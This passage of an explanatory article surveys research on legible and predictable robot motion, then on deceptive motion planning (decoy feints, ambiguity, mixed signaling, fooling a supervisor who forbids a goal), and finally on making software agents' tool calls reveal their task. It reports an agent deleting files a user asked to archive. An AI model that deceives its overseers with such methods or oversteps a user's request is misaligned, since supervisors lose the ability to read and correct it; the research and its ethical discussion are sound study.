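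In another grid, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight there. But the robot takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so they find the route inexplicable. Once the robot has set off, though, there is only one way to finish, so the plan is t-predictable without being explicable. A further grid has several shortest routes to a known goal. All are explicable, but only one leaves a single way to finish after the first action.

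Behavior can also be legible without being explicable, or the reverse. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an office robot that can move down, left or right and never revisits a cell. The observer thinks it is fetching either coffee or the mail. A route that starts efficiently for both errands is explicable but not legible. Another route wanders so far that the robot can no longer reach the mail. By the original definition of legibility, this route signals coffee very clearly, although no sensible robot would fetch coffee that way. A third route is only t-predictable, because its first five steps leave little doubt about the remaining ones but make poor sense for either errand. A robot that has plainly set off for the coffee may still have several equally short ways to get there, which makes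 its behavior legible but not t-predictable.

Explicability is harder to measure than path length. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) assumes that people understand a plan by attaching a task label to each action, and scores the plan from those labels. Chakraborti and colleagues object that people may be able to label every action in a plan they would never have expected. For example, anyone can see that the robot at the window is blocking the light, even if they would never have expected it to do so. Other researchers measure how far the plan is from the nearest one the observer expects, for instance by its extra cost.

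### Plans that give away their endings

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the remaining ones. They calculate it with the same exponential model as before:

P(rest of plan | goal, first t actions) = exp(−λ × cost of the rest) / Σ exp(−λ × cost of each possible way to finish)

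The sum runs over every sequence of actions that would complete the task from the robot's present state. Suppose the intended ending has a cost of 10 and the only alternative has a cost of 10.5. With λ = 1, the observer gives the intended ending a probability of 0.62. If the alternative had a cost of 13, the probability would be 0.95.

The cost of the first t actions cancels out, so a strange opening is not penalized as long as it leaves one good way to finish. When t is 0, there is no opening, and the formula reduces to Dragan's predictability. The robot can also choose an ending that is easy to convey and the opening that conveys it, whereas in legible planning the goal is fixed.

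Fisac and colleagues use a robot that has to visit several targets, which it can visit in any order. In one layout with five targets, the shortest route begins at target 5. Target 4 is the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, it travels further, but people can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The researchers tested this online with three planners, which maximised t-predictability for t = 0, 1 and 2. The planner for t = 0 takes the shortest route. They recruited 242 people and analysed the responses of the 200 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw the robot visit zero, one or two targets and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

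People guessed best when the number of targets they saw matched the number the planner had assumed. The only difference that was not significant was between the planners for t = 1 and t = 2 when people had seen two targets. Across layouts and conditions, the model's probability of a correct guess correlated with people's actual success rate at 0.87. This strongly supports the model, but the size of the improvement is a best case because the researchers picked the 15 layouts with the largest expected gains.

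People did mind the strange openings. Those who saw two targets had no clear preference between the planners for t = 1 and t = 2, and some called the t = 2 planner's opening moves misleading. One person who saw fewer than two targets wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Fisac and colleagues suggest planning for a weighted combination of several values of t, since a robot rarely knows exactly when someone will start paying attention.

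They then tried the planner for t = 1 on a real robot. Fourteen people used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot while a larger one visited five targets on the floor. Participants had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the large robot, so they had to work out its route early. They succeeded significantly more often when it used the planner than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the planner. The test was fairer because its four layouts included some in which the online participants had done better with the shortest route.

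### Adding an unknown explanation

The office robot's wandering route to the coffee scores well for legibility only because the observer model has two hypotheses, coffee and mail. Sreedharan and colleagues add a third, the unknown-model hypothesis, which covers the possibility that the robot may be faulty or doing something the observer hasn't thought of. Under this hypothesis, every possible behaviour has the same small likelihood, as if the robot were acting at random. The observer initially considers this hypothesis less likely than the other two.

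A sensible action is much more likely under some familiar goal than under random behaviour, so the unknown hypothesis loses probability. A strange action is unlikely under every familiar goal, so the unknown hypothesis gains. The same calculation then gives both properties:

Explicability = 1 − P(unknown | prefix)

Legibility = P(true goal | prefix)

The observer's probabilities add up to one, so legibility can never exceed explicability. An observer who is 70% sure that something unknown is going on can't be more than 30% sure of the true goal. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that takes a weighted sum of the unknown hypothesis's probability at each step of the plan and treats it as a cost.

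The 2020 paper reports three online studies of this model's implications. One is that a detour should be more surprising when the robot had more good alternatives. The researchers showed people two nearly identical maps with the same kind of detour, one of which had more routes close to the expected straight line. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the detour averaged 8.2 on the map with more such routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and it comes from the 22 of 34 people who had said they expected a straight line.

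Another implication is that a plan can be explicable whether it fits one goal or several. Sreedharan and colleagues showed some people a path that suited both coffee and mail, and others a path that suited only coffee. The model gave the two paths almost the same explicability, 0.991 and 0.990. On a seven-point scale, surprise averaged 2.2 among the 32 people who saw the ambiguous path and 1.9 among the 31 who saw the other (p = 0.4). The researchers count this as support, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

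The last study tested whether an inexplicable path can still be legible. The scene contained coffee and mail, along with a plant and a bin that the instructions didn't mention, and participants learned that the robot might have other tasks. In one version, the robot moved so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail, which should point strongly to coffee if coffee and mail are the only possible goals. But 27 of 30 people answered that its goal was neither. When the robot took a sensible path to the coffee, 28 of 31 identified its goal correctly.

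This result agrees with the earlier finding that viewers of a wildly exaggerated path began to doubt both goals. But it doesn't show that the odd path alone made people suspicious. The researchers had placed an unrelated object in the direction of each path, so some people may have thought the robot was heading for the plant or the bin. In either case the list of candidate goals was too short, so the lesson for a designer is much the same.

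### The two bottles again

The unknown-model hypothesis also changes the earlier example of two bottles. Each bottle keeps its weight of exp(−extra path length), and the unknown hypothesis gets a constant weight of 0.2, chosen arbitrarily for illustration. We then divide each weight by the total, as before.

| Waypoint | Weight of true goal | Weight of other goal | P(true goal), two hypotheses | P(true goal), with unknown | P(unknown) |
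|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the direct path | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| (2, 1) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

With only two hypotheses, the widest swing looked clearest. With the unknown hypothesis added, the probability of the true goal rises and then falls as the swing widens, and the widest swing is no better than the direct path. At this height above the start, the best position is about 1.2 units to the right. The detour to (10, 1), which left the original observer 87% sure of the right-hand bottle, now makes the observer almost certain of the unknown hypothesis. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed this kind of decline and used a trust region as a cap to avoid it, whereas here the decline follows from the observer's reasoning.

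The route to a position also matters again, because the cost of the prefix no longer cancels. The unknown hypothesis has a constant weight that doesn't include that cost. If the hand goes to (−1, 1) first and then crosses to (1, 1), the true goal's probability there is 0.28 instead of 0.55, and that of the unknown hypothesis is 0.56.

The position of the peak depends on the constant. When it is 0.05, the true goal's probability at the three waypoints is 0.53, 0.62 and 0.66, so the widest of these swings is again the clearest, and the decline begins at a wider swing. The designer still has to supply a number, as with the trust region, but this one describes how readily the observer concludes that the robot is doing something else. Researchers could estimate it by asking viewers how likely that seems, as Dragan and Srinivasa did for two sizes of exaggeration.

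### Making the observer's belief part of the reward

Planning with these measures requires a method that can handle actions with uncertain results. The standard tool is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each step. The planner searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

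Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), add an observer. Their observer-aware Markov decision process includes a list of types, which may be the robot's possible goals, intentions or abilities, and a rule for how the observer's belief about the type changes. A Bayesian observer applies Bayes' rule after each action and its result, and the updated belief becomes the prior for the next step.

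The reward can depend on this belief. For legibility, the robot earns more reward the more certain the observer is of its true goal. For explicability, it loses reward when the observer thinks its behaviour is random.

In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot can stack blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient first move for ARMS is to unstack the S, but that is also a good start on RAMS. The most legible policy first puts the R on top of the A, after which RAMS takes more effort to spell than ARMS. In a maze with two goals, the robot makes a detour to show which one it is heading for, and the detour gets smaller when the reward also includes explicability. The reward can also be for conveying something other than a goal. For example, a self-driving car shows that it has detected a pedestrian by braking immediately instead of waiting until it is close to the crosswalk.

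Planning becomes harder because the best next action can depend on how the robot reached its present state. A robot might reach a doorway by a route that has made its goal clear or by one that hasn't. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best next action would be the same in both cases, so the planner could store one value for the doorway. Here the robot may still need a detour if its goal is unclear. The planner therefore has to consider histories, or combinations of states and beliefs, and with four actions there are more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. The usual methods for planning with uncertain information don't help much, because many of them require the reward to be a linear function of belief, and the distance from certainty is not linear.

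Miura and Zilberstein proved that, for a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, deciding whether a policy can reach a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with problem size, and no efficient general method is known for them. The problem remains intractable (NP-hard) even if actions always have the intended result and the robot must choose them from its current state alone.

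The problem would probably be harder still if the observer could act. Miura and Zilberstein avoid this by assuming that the observer only watches, that the robot knows how the observer reasons, and that both can see everything. In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian walks on without reacting to the car. The model can therefore be used to make the car's intention clear, but not to calculate whether the pedestrian would benefit from knowing it.

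In tests on small problems, an exact method failed to solve some of the maze and car examples within an hour. An approximate method, which samples possible futures at random, improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one where the ordinary policy was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later presented approximate methods with theoretical guarantees. The method in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* avoids this computational difficulty by rewarding each action for its own clarity, so the planner doesn't need to track what the observer has already worked out.

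### When the observer sees only part of the plan

In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) drop the assumption that the observer sees everything. The robot knows what the observer can see and plans accordingly. What the observer tries to infer can also change over time, so the model covers guesses about the robot's next action or position as well as its goal. These changes leave the worst-case complexity unchanged.

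They tested the model in simulated mazes where the observer sees the robot only in certain cells. The table compares the model's policy with an ordinary planner's optimal route. The figures are total penalties, so lower is better. The totals for legibility and for predicting the next action include a penalty for travel.

| What the robot tries to achieve | Observer-aware policy | Cheapest route |
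|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | 3.59 | 4.12 |
| Legibility, middle goal | 3.10 | 3.56 |
| Explicability | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Predictable next action | 1.61 | 3.41 |
| Predictable next position | 2.46 | 8.40 |

Legibility improves by about 13%, much less than predictability does. Lepers and colleagues emphasise the larger gains over a different baseline, but that baseline sometimes takes a wrong step at random.

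When rewarded for legibility, the robot signals that it is heading for the left goal by going to the leftmost visible cell and returning to it several times before finishing. Each time it appears there and disappears without moving along the visible row, the modelled observer becomes surer of the left goal. A person might well think the robot was stuck. The legibility reward doesn't include the unknown-model hypothesis, so only the extra travel discourages this behaviour. When rewarded for explicability, the robot passes once through a visible cell that suits all three goals, so its behaviour looks sensible but doesn't reveal which one it is heading for.

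One policy designed to make the robot's next action predictable never finishes the task. The observer loses track of the robot but keeps predicting "down", and the robot, in a cell the observer can't see, keeps choosing "down", so every prediction is correct. Lepers and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty for travel, which gives an endless plan an infinite total penalty.

### Legible plans from ordinary planners

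Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use an existing planner instead of building a special one. The planner first generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then estimates how clearly each plan conveys that goal, step by step, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest score.

To estimate an observer's guess, the method compares the most efficient plan for each goal with the most efficient one that includes the actions seen so far. If the two are equally efficient, the actions make good sense for that goal. The method can make this comparison in the observer's version of the problem while measuring efficiency in the robot's own. In one example, a rescue robot knows about obstacles that are missing from its commander's map. It crosses some of them to stay away from rooms that the commander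 might take for its destination.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. The table shows some of the results when the modelled observer sees every action. A value of 1 means no change from the most efficient plan.

| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
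|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, plans only 10% longer were noticeably more legible. In the grid, longer plans were barely more legible, and in intrusion detection the method found no improvement. Allowing a robot extra steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a legible plan exists. The legibility figures are ratios of a score, so a value of 3 doesn't mean that the observer is three times as likely to guess correctly.

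Persiani and Hellström found that plans in logistics and block-stacking grew long because the robot could keep raising its legibility score by repeating loops of actions. This is the task-planning version of endlessly exaggerating a movement. A small penalty on plan length shortened the plans considerably, but a penalty ten times larger removed nearly all the gain in legibility. As with the trust region, someone has to choose how much inefficiency to allow, and the right amount depends on the domain. The observers in these tests were all simulated, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their measure matches what people find clear.

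## How the same method can mislead an observer

A robot that can calculate how people will interpret its motion can also plan motion that they will misinterpret. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) plans such motion using the same observer model that earlier work had used for legibility.

### Reversing the objective

A legible trajectory keeps the probability of the true goal high. The most deceptive trajectory keeps it as low as possible throughout the movement:

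minimise ∫ P(true goal | prefix up to time t) dt

This is the legibility score with its sign reversed and without the weight on early moments. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* keeps that weight and defines illegibility by replacing the probability of the true goal with one minus that probability, so a trajectory's legibility and illegibility always add to 1.

Dragan and colleagues wrote separate objectives for three ways of deceiving. A robot can exaggerate its motion towards a decoy, which is a candidate goal it is not going to:

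maximise ∫ P(decoy | prefix up to time t) dt

With only two candidate goals, maximising the probability of the decoy goal is the same as minimising the probability of the true goal, because the two probabilities add up to one. With more goals, the robot also has to choose which one to use as the decoy.

A robot can instead switch between suggesting one goal and suggesting another. If σ(t) is the goal it suggests at time t, the objective is:

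maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | prefix up to time t) dt

In the version tested, the robot's motion suggested the decoy during the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal during the second and fourth.

Finally, a robot can stay ambiguous by keeping the two goals about equally probable:

minimise ∫ |P(true goal | prefix) − P(other goal | prefix)| dt

In the two-bottle scene, a feint to (−1, 1) misleads the modelled observer as much as a legible swing to (1, 1) informs them. But the feint leaves the hand on the wrong side, so the whole path is 22% longer than the direct one, compared with 7% for the swing. An ambiguous path that goes straight up the middle to (0, 2) before turning is 3% longer than the direct one and keeps the two bottles equally probable for nearly half the trip.

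### Which deceptions fool people

Dragan and colleagues asked six volunteers and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a dot in 11 scenes. In the main scenes, 67% of the volunteers' paths exaggerated the dot's movement towards a decoy goal, and many of these circled the decoy before moving on. Another 7% went to the decoy by the ordinary straight route, 14% switched between goals, and about 5% stayed ambiguous. The animator also preferred using a decoy to an ambiguous path he had drawn, because he thought it would make observers believe in the wrong goal for longer and more confidently.

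The researchers then compared exaggeration, switching and ambiguity in an online study. They recruited 360 people and analysed the responses of the 313 who passed a control question. Each person watched a video that stopped at one of six points along the path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all pairwise differences were significant (p < .0001).

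The model predicted that exaggeration would fool people most, but ambiguity fooled them more than predicted. Many viewers were very confident that the dot was heading for one side when it was moving straight up the middle. The result for switching is less reliable because it depends on which goal the dot seemed to be heading for when the video stopped.

Another study, with 234 people, compared the planner's exaggerated path with the animator's path and one volunteer's. All three were more deceptive than a straight path. The planner's path revealed the goal soonest because a smooth curve has to start turning early, and 65% of viewers guessed correctly near the end. The volunteer's path, which hovered around the decoy, was the most deceptive at that stage.

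Exaggeration also misled people watching a real robot arm. Some of them explained that the first part of the reach would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. They were applying the principle of rational action, which the planner had exploited. When the arm finally turned towards its true goal, some of them explained the turn away, for example as an adjustment of the hand before it went back to the decoy.

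### Playing against a deceptive robot

To learn how people feel about a robot that has tricked them, which fooling them in a video doesn't show, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game with a robot. The players tried to work out which of two bottles the robot was reaching for and grab it first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds, once to each bottle, and then made a deceptive reach.

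Seven people thought the robot had deceived them intentionally, and five thought it had done so unintentionally. Three of those five blamed the arm's mechanics, and one of them said the robot "had to stretch its arm out". The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, so they attributed the trick to the programmer rather than the robot.

After the deceptive reach, participants rated the robot as a better opponent (p < .001) and trusted it less (p < .01). They also found it more engaging (p = .032), but this result was no longer significant after correcting for multiple ratings. The rise in perceived intelligence was not significant (p = .11), although the paper's discussion lists it as significant. Several people said they trusted the robot less because they now knew it could trick them, even though it had followed the rules. One person's trust did not fall, because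 the robot had not broken any rules. No comparison group played a third round with predictable motion, so some of the change could have come from losing the bottle.

A robot that always exaggerates its motion towards a decoy should become easy to predict. If there are two bottles, anyone who notices the habit can pick the one the robot seems to be avoiding. The researchers therefore modelled repeated deception as a game in which the robot signals either its true goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts the signal or infers the opposite. Each cell in the payoff table gives the person's payoff, then the robot's.

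| | Robot signals true goal | Robot signals decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts the signal | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Person distrusts the signal | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the robot signals the decoy with probability *p*. A person who always trusts the signal gets 1 − 2*p* on average, and one who always distrusts it gets 2*p* − 1. The person can therefore gain by trusting the signal if *p* is below one half, or by distrusting it if *p* is above one half. The robot can prevent this only by choosing at random each time, with *p* equal to one half. The person is then right half the time, the same as if they had guessed without watching.

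To test this, the researchers recruited 60 people and analysed the responses of 51. Each person played six rounds against a dot that always exaggerated, always stayed ambiguous, or mixed true and false signals after an initial false one. They guessed the dot's goal halfway through each movement and then saw where it went.

Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had become much less effective, and ambiguity was significantly more deceptive than exaggeration (p < .01). Mixing truthful and false signals produced the most wrong guesses overall. People who had seen some truthful signals kept trusting the dot, so its false signals continued to fool them.

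But the mixed sequence contained four false signals and only two true ones. Anyone who believed every signal would have been wrong four times out of six, whereas ambiguous motion misled people about half the time. The comparison therefore favoured mixing. Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to become indistinguishable over a much longer game. The payoffs also leave out the effort of moving. In the two-bottle scene, an even mix of swings to (1, 1) and feints to (−1, 1) lengthens the path by about 14% on average, compared with 3% for ambiguous motion, so once people have stopped trusting the robot, ambiguous motion gets the same result with less effort.

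### When an observer should believe a detour

The observer in this model takes every movement at face value, as if the robot had no reason to mislead anyone. If the robot might have such a reason, the observer needs some other reason to believe its signals. Economists who study signaling in general have found that a signal can be credible when the sender gains from being understood correctly, or when the sender would lose more than it gained by sending the signal falsely.

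To illustrate shared interests, *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, the firm can just ask her, but if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her answer.

Many cases lie between these two. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey approximate information, and that signals can be more informative when their preferences are more similar. If their interests are exactly opposed, a signal can't help either side when the sender gives up nothing to send it. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* that every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same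 payoffs as one in which the signal is meaningless. The half-and-half strategy is an example. In the tea experiment, by contrast, the robot's task was to help the person, so the person could believe its detour without considering what the robot gave up to make it.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a costly signal can work when interests conflict. Suppose an employer can't tell workers who are worth 1 from workers who are worth 2, so it pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75, which is less than the extra pay of 1. The less productive workers don't, because it would cost them 1.5. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two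 groups. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A legible detour can meet the same condition. Suppose a supervisor lets a robot take the right-hand bottle but stops it if it seems to be going for the left-hand one. The robot then gains from appearing to go right, whichever bottle its target is. A robot going left can begin with the same swing as one going right, then turn back. The table shows how much further each robot travels than it would on the direct path.

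| Waypoint | Extra travel if going right | Extra travel if going left | Difference | P(right-hand bottle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the direct path | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| (1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| (2, 1) | 1.28 | 2.36 | 1.08 | 0.75 |

The false signal always requires a longer movement than the true one. The extra distance is *d*, which the observer model also used to calculate its probabilities. It equals the hand's distance from the left-hand bottle minus its distance from the right-hand one. So in this symmetric scene, the more confident the modelled observer is, the more extra distance a deceiver would have to cover to turn back.

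Whether that is enough depends on how much the deceiver would gain. If appearing to go right is worth between 0.29 and 0.90 units of travel, only a robot that is really going right will swing to (1, 1), and the supervisor can trust the swing. If it is worth more than 0.90, both robots will swing and the supervisor learns nothing from it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls the first outcome a separating equilibrium and the second a pooling equilibrium. In most settings where deception is a worry, the forbidden bottle would surely be worth more than a detour of less than a quarter of the trip.

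An honest robot could swing wider to discourage a deceiver with more to gain, but this soon becomes wasteful. Turning back adds at most 2 units of travel, the distance between the bottles. If the deception were worth 10 units of travel, the honest robot would have to travel at least 8 extra units to distinguish itself, and well before it had gone that far, people would think it had broken down.

The deceptive robot also travels the extra distance only after the waypoint. Both robots follow the same path until then, so a supervisor who looks away at the waypoint has already been fooled, while one who keeps watching will see the deceptive robot turn back. A detour is therefore better evidence of intent when the observer can wait, but legible motion is meant to save people from waiting.

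When the bottles are far apart, at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), following the first quarter of the direct path to one bottle adds no distance for an honest robot and 1.05 units for a deceiver heading to the other. Dragan and colleagues likewise find that, with two goals, deception takes more energy when it is easier to be legible. Motion is therefore least credible when the goals are close together, which is also when people most need a signal. But a deceiver willing to use the extra energy can be very convincing when the goals are far apart. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* reports a simulation with goals in opposite directions in which the modelled observer was nearly 100% sure, partway through the movement, that the robot was heading for the decoy.

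In the bottle-grabbing game, the extra effort of an exaggerated swing doesn't make it a credible signal, because the robot gains when people mistake its goal. A robot going right has no reason to exaggerate its swing to the right, except to make people believe a later feint.

A reputation can serve the same purpose as a costly signal. Spence limits his theory to people who enter the market too rarely to build one. A robot that works with the same people every day can build a reputation, and one feint could make them doubt its signals for weeks. For such a robot, future cooperation may be a stronger reason to signal honestly than the length of a detour.

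### Deceiving under uncertainty, and against observers who learn

A robot on a real street can't be sure how long a feint will take. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) plan deception for an agent whose actions have uncertain results. Their planner considers only policies that give the agent the highest possible probability of reaching its true goal. It finds the most deceptive of these, whereas gradient methods can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

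The model also includes how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the agent can mislead them just by leaving the shortest routes to its true goal. If they expect less, it has to go closer to the decoy. If they expect almost random movement, nothing the agent does will suggest a particular goal, so it can't mislead them this way and might as well take the shortest route.

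Savas and colleagues recruited 320 people for an online study and showed them partial paths through a grid with obstacles. Their planner caused wrong guesses about the agent's goal ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the gradient method of Dragan and colleagues. A simple rule by Masters and Sardina, which sends the agent to a decoy first, also worked well. In a second study, with 240 people and four goals, the rule picked a decoy that lay on the way to the true goal, and the Savas planner did much better. The Savas planner was not significantly better than the gradient method at making people's first guess wrong, but it more often kept the true goal out of their top two guesses.

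The researchers also simulated a trip across Manhattan using real traffic speeds. When the agent needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, it took the shortest route. With 40 minutes, it had time to head for the decoy first.

All of this assumes the observer never learns. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 trips observed by a neural network that saw about half of each route, guessed the destination, and then learned the answer. Deceptive routes that followed a fixed pattern worked at first but soon revealed the destination. An agent that adjusted its policy after every trip did better, but its adjustments lagged behind the observer's learning. Their own method also accounts for how the observer is likely to learn next. It kept the probability the observer assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, with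 slightly longer routes.

In a further test, simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent. They caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the agent used, but the increase was slower with the new method. After each trip, the agent was also told the probability the observer had assigned to each destination, an advantage a real robber would not give it. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends deception to groups of agents that replan as they go, but it assumes an observer who only watches and expects optimal paths.

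### Reasons to conceal a goal, and objections

Some of these agents have good reasons to hide where they are going. Cao and colleagues cite a truck carrying cash, and Savas and colleagues cite a delivery drone that might be attacked. Concealment can also protect other people's privacy. A hospital robot that regularly takes medicine to one room may reveal something about the patient there. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes a planner by Yu and colleagues that keeps robots away from crowds and private offices, so fewer people see a sensitive task and the robot sees less of those around it.

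A robot rarely needs a decoy to keep its destination private. The hospital robot can use a quiet corridor or delay the turn that reveals where it is going, and neither suggests anything false. This matters ethically because a decoy may lead someone to act on a mistake, while someone who can't tell where the robot is going is aware of their uncertainty. There are exceptions, since many viewers of the ambiguous dot were confident anyway.

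The most obvious objection to deceptive robots is that they damage trust. One reply, which is reasonable for games, is that people accept feints in sport and would find a robot opponent dull without them. But trust fell in the 12-person game too, and nobody measured whether it would also fall when the same robot was supposed to help. For example, people who have seen a household robot bluff at cards may trust it less when it hands them a hot pan.

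People also can't object to a deception they don't notice, and three of the 12 players attributed the robot's feint to its mechanics. Designers could address this by telling people in advance that the robot may bluff. This wouldn't ruin the game, because the half-and-half strategy works equally well against someone who knows about it.

Dragan and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a robot tricks physiotherapy patients into exerting more force. The deception may help the patients recover, but it takes away information they might use to decide when to stop. Patients could agree beforehand to inaccurate feedback without knowing when they would get it, as long as they could still stop whenever they wanted.

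A feint can also mislead people it wasn't meant for. If a drone heads for the wrong roof to confuse an attacker, it also confuses everyone below. The earlier simulations with several observers showed how hard it is to mislead one person while informing another who sees the same motion. The drone could radio its real destination to trusted people, but not to every passer-by.

Finally, publishing these methods could help people build robots that deceive for bad reasons. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot able to plan deception can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and so avoid misleading people by accident. In the tea experiment, for example, a participant felt tricked by a robot whose planner did not account for observers at all. A designer could use the same calculation to reject any path that makes a wrong goal look much more likely than the right one.

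## Making a software agent's actions reveal its task

A software agent can mislead its user by accident too. Such an agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to run commands, fill in web forms or send emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one case, an agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Both tasks may begin with a search for the files, so the user may get no warning from the first step.

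The arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* moved in a way that showed which of the user's goals it had inferred. A software agent could also choose actions that show how it has understood a request, but only part of the theory is easy to apply to software.

### From trajectories to tool calls

For a software agent, the trajectory is the sequence of tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command that lists a folder. The candidate goals are the plausible readings of the user's request. Both ideas carry over naturally because observer-aware planning already handles tasks made up of separate steps.

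The cost function is harder to translate. It can include the number of steps, the time they take and the permissions the agent uses, but these have no common unit. A user might prefer ten extra steps to one that gives the agent access to their whole drive. Many users also don't know the shortest series of commands for a job, though they can see that a straight reach is short, so they can't easily tell which task a command would be an efficient step toward.

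The time weighting also has to change. The weight should drop to zero at the agent's first irreversible action instead of declining steadily, because the user needs to understand what the agent intends before then. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes test environments with 541 tools, 365 of which only read or check information. Agents therefore have many harmless steps that could show how they have interpreted a request. For example, looking up the company's rules on deletion suggests a plan to delete and changes nothing.

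The main weakness of the comparison is that the user and the agent share no physical space. Someone watching a robot arm sees the hand and both bottles at once, while an agent's user sees a record of its calls, which may not show what those calls did. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary command to build a program also runs a malicious script that reads the user's private login key.

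The agent would therefore have to judge clarity from the record, much as Persiani and Hellström score plans in the observer's version of the problem. They also simulated observers who missed a random 80% of the actions and details. When plans were not penalized for length, the missing information cut the gain in legibility over the most efficient plans from a factor of 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics and from 2.44 to 1.59 in block-stacking, but raised it from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. A short summary of an agent's work could similarly remove much of the benefit of legible action.

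Software agents can also act much faster than robots. A robot arm takes seconds to reach a bottle, which gives people time to react. An agent may carry out hundreds of file operations in a session and finish before the user has read the first line of its output. Even attentive users struggle to keep up. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them.

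Many people read the record of an agent's actions only after it has acted, when a clear early signal can no longer prevent a mistake. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it fully. A participant in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) said developers usually start thinking about transparency when things don't go as expected.

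These readers need a well-organised record. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done, and a better display raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. Extra detail can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand, according to earlier work cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" more broadly, to mean making an agent's plans, tool choices and reasoning understandable. An agent could meet that standard with a good explanation, even if its actions revealed nothing about its task until the end.

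### Archive or delete?

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" the old files in a folder. The user wants to archive them, but the agent thinks the request means to delete them. A quick plan would be to find the files nobody has opened for two years, then erase them. A slower plan would be to find those files and move them to the recycle bin with the first command, wait ten minutes, then empty the bin.

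The user assumes the agent has probably understood, so they give the delete reading a prior probability of 0.3. The table shows invented likelihoods for each first command and the posterior probabilities calculated from them with Bayes' rule.

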